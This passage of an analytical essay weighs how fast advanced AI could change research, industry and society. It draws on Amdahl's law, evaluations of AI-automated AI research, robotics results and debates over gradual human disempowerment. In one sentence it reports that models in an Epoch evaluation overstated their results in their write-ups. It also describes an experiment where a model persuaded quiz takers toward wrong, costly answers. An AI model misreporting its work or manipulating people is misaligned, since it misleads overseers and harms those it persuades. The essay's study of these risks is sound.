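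This is a fair point about learning, though teenagers have also spent sixteen years watching how things move. But however quickly a company's cars learn to drive, the company needs hundreds of millions of miles to show directly that they kill fewer people than human drivers do, because American roads have roughly one death for every 80 million miles driven. An AI might likewise find a treatment in an afternoon, but doctors would still need years to find out whether it causes cancer.

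### What slows a fast thinker

Economists say that adding more of one input, such as labour, helps less when something else is in short supply. An air force with too few planes gains nothing from more pilots. Amodei proposes asking the same question about intelligence. He imagines millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and lists what would hold them back:

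- Cells grow, animals age and people answer messages at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Some of the necessary data do not exist yet.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict much better than people already do.
- Laws, habits and governments slow things down, and a well-behaved AI would not break the law or harm people to get around them.
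- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Amdahl's law gives a way to calculate how much such delays matter. The computer designer Gene Amdahl was interested in how much faster a program would run if many processors shared part of the work, but the same arithmetic applies to any project. Let *p* be the share of a project's time that people spend thinking, and suppose that an AI does this part *s* times faster. The thinking then takes *p*/*s* of the original time, and everything else still takes 1 − *p*. The whole project therefore goes faster by a factor of

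1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If 80 percent of the time spent on a project is thinking and the AI thinks 1,000 times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.2 + 0.0008), or about 5. If 99 percent is thinking, the factor is 1/(0.01 + 0.00099), or about 91.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
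| 50 percent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80 percent | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 99 percent | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

The table shows why estimates of AI's effects vary so much. Two people can agree that a system will think 1,000 times faster and still disagree by a factor of 18 about how much it will speed up a project, because one thinks waiting takes up 1 percent of the project's time and the other thinks 20 percent.

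Much of the time it takes to develop a new drug is spent waiting for results. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that clinical trials often require thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. If a drug needed two years of thought and ten years of trials, doing the thinking instantly would cut the total from twelve years to ten.

But Amdahl's law assumes that the waiting time stays the same, and a clever system would look for ways to shorten it. In the project that is 80 percent thinking, halving the other 20 percent would raise the overall speedup from 5 times to about 10, whereas going from thinking 1,000 times faster to thinking instantly would hardly change it. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many delays over time, for example by developing laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals. He thinks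 that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells, and that more talented researchers could increase the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more.

The law also describes how long one project takes, not how many can run at once. A hundred teams could run ten-year trials at the same time if there were enough patients, doctors and money. Amodei thinks many discoveries are independent of one another, so many AI systems could pursue them in parallel. After a long wait, many new treatments might arrive at about the same time.

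### When the experiments run on computers

Waiting might matter much less in AI research, because most of its experiments are computer programs. Progress could also produce more intelligent systems, which might then speed up the research further. The evidence from 2026 on how far this has happened is mixed.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models being tested had never seen the paper that described this method, and they could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computer time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, achieving 15 percent of the human method's gain, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The models' write-ups also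 overstated the results.

The experiments were fast and the score was clear, yet the models fell far short of an option known to exist. This counts against the idea that today's systems can reliably find valuable options without long experiments. However, it was only one method, and models from the same year proved the Riemann hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture, so their ability to find things is very uneven.

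AI systems do better on ordinary research work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on tasks that Epoch's staff regularly do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. In an earlier, smaller attempt, AI had failed every task.

Companies report different effects of AI on their own pace. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Amdahl's law may explain how AI could write most of the code without significantly speeding up progress. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging are only about a third of a software engineer's work,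 so even if AI did them instantly, the whole job would go only 1.5 times faster. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the evaluation group METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR thought that AI's contribution probably accounted for most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further. If AI had caused a full doubling just by doing existing work faster, Amdahl's law implies that it must have sped up at least half of that work.

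METR also analysed OpenAI's figures on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. Its *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Better prediction tends to make a model more capable, but a loss that falls seven times faster does not mean that models gain useful abilities seven times faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

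All this makes a large gap in intelligence, which premise 3 requires, more plausible. It could also help one developer's system get ahead of everyone else's. But it does not show that cancer research or factory construction will speed up by a similar amount, because most delays in those fields occur outside computers.

### Getting things built

A system on a computer can already act through people. Amodei assumes a powerful AI would order materials, give instructions and direct experiments over the internet, much as a senior scientist directs graduate students. Large engineering projects work this way too, with different people designing and assembling an airliner. So an AI without a robot body could still build something unfamiliar, but it would need money, suppliers and people willing to follow plans they may not understand.

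Robots would reduce that dependence on people. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. General-purpose language models can now control robots too. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at tasks with a simulated humanoid.

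These advances bring machines closer to carrying out an AI's plans, but the tasks are still simple. If a robot succeeded 96 percent of the time at each step of a 20-step job and could not correct its mistakes, it would finish the job only 44 percent of the time (0.96^20). Packing parts in an existing factory is also much easier than building a new kind of factory. Until robots can do that, they will mostly make things that people have already designed production lines for.

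Software agents have a similar problem. Narayanan and his team tested models from three leading companies over about two years. The models' accuracy rose dramatically, but their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability here includes whether models give the same result each time and detect their own failures. An agent that gets 70 percent of tasks right may be useful if it always succeeds at the same 70 percent, but much less so if any task might fail. Unreliability would do the most harm in plans with many steps.

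Factories can take a long time to make use of a new technology. When electricity arrived, owners at first replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else, which brought little benefit. According to Narayanan, it took 40 years for factories to learn to supply power wherever it was needed, and for layout, training and labour laws to change to match. He expects the same slow reorganisation with AI.

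The AI Futures Project objects that the most eager users determine how fast AI spreads, and that the ones that matter are AI labs, governments and armed forces. This seems right for practical reach. If one well-funded laboratory could produce an effect that nobody else could conceive, the effect would be possible even if no other organisation had adopted AI. The electricity example is better evidence of how long a whole economy takes to change.

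### Whether other people would stop it

People do not have to understand a plan to block it. A drug regulator can refuse to approve a medicine until a trial shows that it is safe, even if no one can follow the reasoning that led to it. A bank can freeze an account, and a landowner can refuse to sell. These powers cover whole classes of action, so people can use them to block plans they never imagined. They are less useful against an effect that needs no permission and nobody notices.

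Blocking also requires people who want to do it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose most of their influence without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or any plot by AI systems. Governments and companies have had to consider people's interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. If machines did these things better, that pressure would weaken. Organisations that kept people in charge would tend to lose to those that did not, and companies that profited from AI could use their wealth to influence politics and culture in AI's favour.

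If this is right, people would gradually lose their means of resisting, so nobody might need to outwit them. But the process would be fairly easy to see. People can already see jobs disappear and companies lobby, and voters might act while they still have power. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, since a government that protected its workers might fall behind one that did not. Their scenario is more like the gorilla problem than a story about inconceivable effects, because everyone could understand each step and still fail to stop it.

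### Power, and people who use AI

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and another computer scientist, Sayash Kapoor, argue that AI's effects depend on power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment", rather than on intelligence, which is hard to define across species. Humans gained most of their power through technology, while their brains hardly changed. AI is another technology, so its abilities add to the power of the people who use it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think AI acting alone should be compared with people who have AI, not with people who lack it, and they see no useful sense in which the AI alone would be more intelligent.

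Their idea of power is similar to practical reach, and their account of history fits the evidence that cumulative culture made humans powerful. Narayanan adds that a visitor from the ancient past would find people today superintelligent because of their knowledge and tools. He hopes that people will remain ahead in the same way, which he calls "co-superintelligence".

A person with an AI can always do at least as well as the AI alone by letting it decide everything, but then the person contributes nothing. A person who insists on understanding each decision will slow the AI down. Suppose an AI does in one minute what takes a person a 40-hour week, and the person needs an hour to check it. Together they take 61 minutes, which is about 39 times faster than the person working alone but 61 times slower than the unchecked AI. Teams of humans and computers could once beat computers alone at chess,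 but today a person who overrules a top program will usually choose a worse move.

Whether people stay ahead therefore depends partly on what they allow AI systems to do. Narayanan says that a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would already be dystopian, even if the systems were well behaved, and that preventing it will take laws and political effort. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that competition will push companies to remove the person who takes an hour to check. Laws could stop that if every serious competitor had to obey them.

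Using people with AI as the baseline also does less to rule out inconceivable effects than it seems to. If a scientist approves an AI's plan without being able to follow it, and the plan produces something no human had conceived, then a human with AI has brought about an effect that was still beyond human conception. Unlike gorillas, people can use the technology themselves, and they would lose that advantage only if they could no longer direct the AI or judge its results. Narayanan wants new specialists to interpret AI-generated science so that people can understand it, as mathematicians have begun to do with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

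The AI Futures Project argues that a future AI could be plainly more intelligent than a human, even if intelligence is hard to define, just as a jumbo jet is plainly larger than a human. It answers the objection about defining intelligence with a parody, citing a 2017 paper by Ben Garfinkel and others, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*. By the objection's reasoning, no machine could be larger than a human, because size also has many dimensions. It isn't obvious whether a snake 40 feet long and 6 inches wide is larger than a person, and a person standing on top of a train might count as larger than the train.

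The parody works against the complaint that the word "superintelligence" has no meaning, but it is less effective against the argument about power. Comparing the sizes of a person and a train doesn't show who controls where the train goes, which is what matters for that argument.

### Two predictions to check

Narayanan and Kapoor make the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They reason that luck and unpredictable human behaviour account for most of the remaining error in these fields, so people are already close to the best possible performance.

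The AI Futures Project accepts that some error is unavoidable but sees no reason why human performance should be the limit. In 1980, the best forecasters were probably professional pundits. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified "superforecasters" who did better, and teams and statistical methods then improved on them. At each stage, someone might have mistaken the record for the limit. The project compares this to concluding that nothing can go faster than 25 miles an hour because the fastest human can't. But it agrees that forecasting may be closer to its limit than most fields. Narayanan and Kapoor would also expect forecasting to have improved through better tools, as it did.

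Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not forecast meaningfully better than people has not clearly failed. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters still beat the best language model on its test, though it projected that models would catch up in about a year. Matching superforecasters would not contradict the prediction. AI's success with hurricane forecasts does not refute it either, because storms, unlike people, do not respond to forecasts.

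There is some evidence that AI can outperform ordinary people at persuasion. In a 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, people took a quiz for money while either another person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards particular answers. The human persuaders earned a bonus for succeeding, but the model was more persuasive, even when it argued for wrong answers that cost the quiz takers money. However, the humans were not trained persuaders, and giving up a small quiz bonus is far less serious than handing over one's savings. The experiment does not show that an AI could make people do whatever it was trying to get them to do.

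By November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan were putting more emphasis on how much AI could change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they describe advanced AI as transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still think that human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI affects society. They also see a growing gap between tasks whose results a computer can check and open-ended ones. As evidence, they report that in their own tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced.

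Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who treat a bottleneck as the end of the discussion. When someone responds to predictions of rapid cures by pointing to slow clinical trials, Kapoor and colleagues ask whether the trials could be sped up, for example by testing some drugs in simulations or changing how regulators work. This brings them closer to Amodei, who also expects delays to shrink as people and AI systems work on them. They differ mostly on who would remove the delays and how long it would take.

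The AI Futures Project says it disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about self-improvement. It expects that within two to ten years of its reply, AI systems will begin improving themselves in a loop, and that the results will make today's estimates of what AI cannot do irrelevant. Narayanan answers that such a loop could happen inside a laboratory without removing the obstacles outside it. A much more capable system might get around those obstacles in ways nobody has thought of, but it would still have to find those ways, and some would require building equipment, running trials or persuading people to cooperate.
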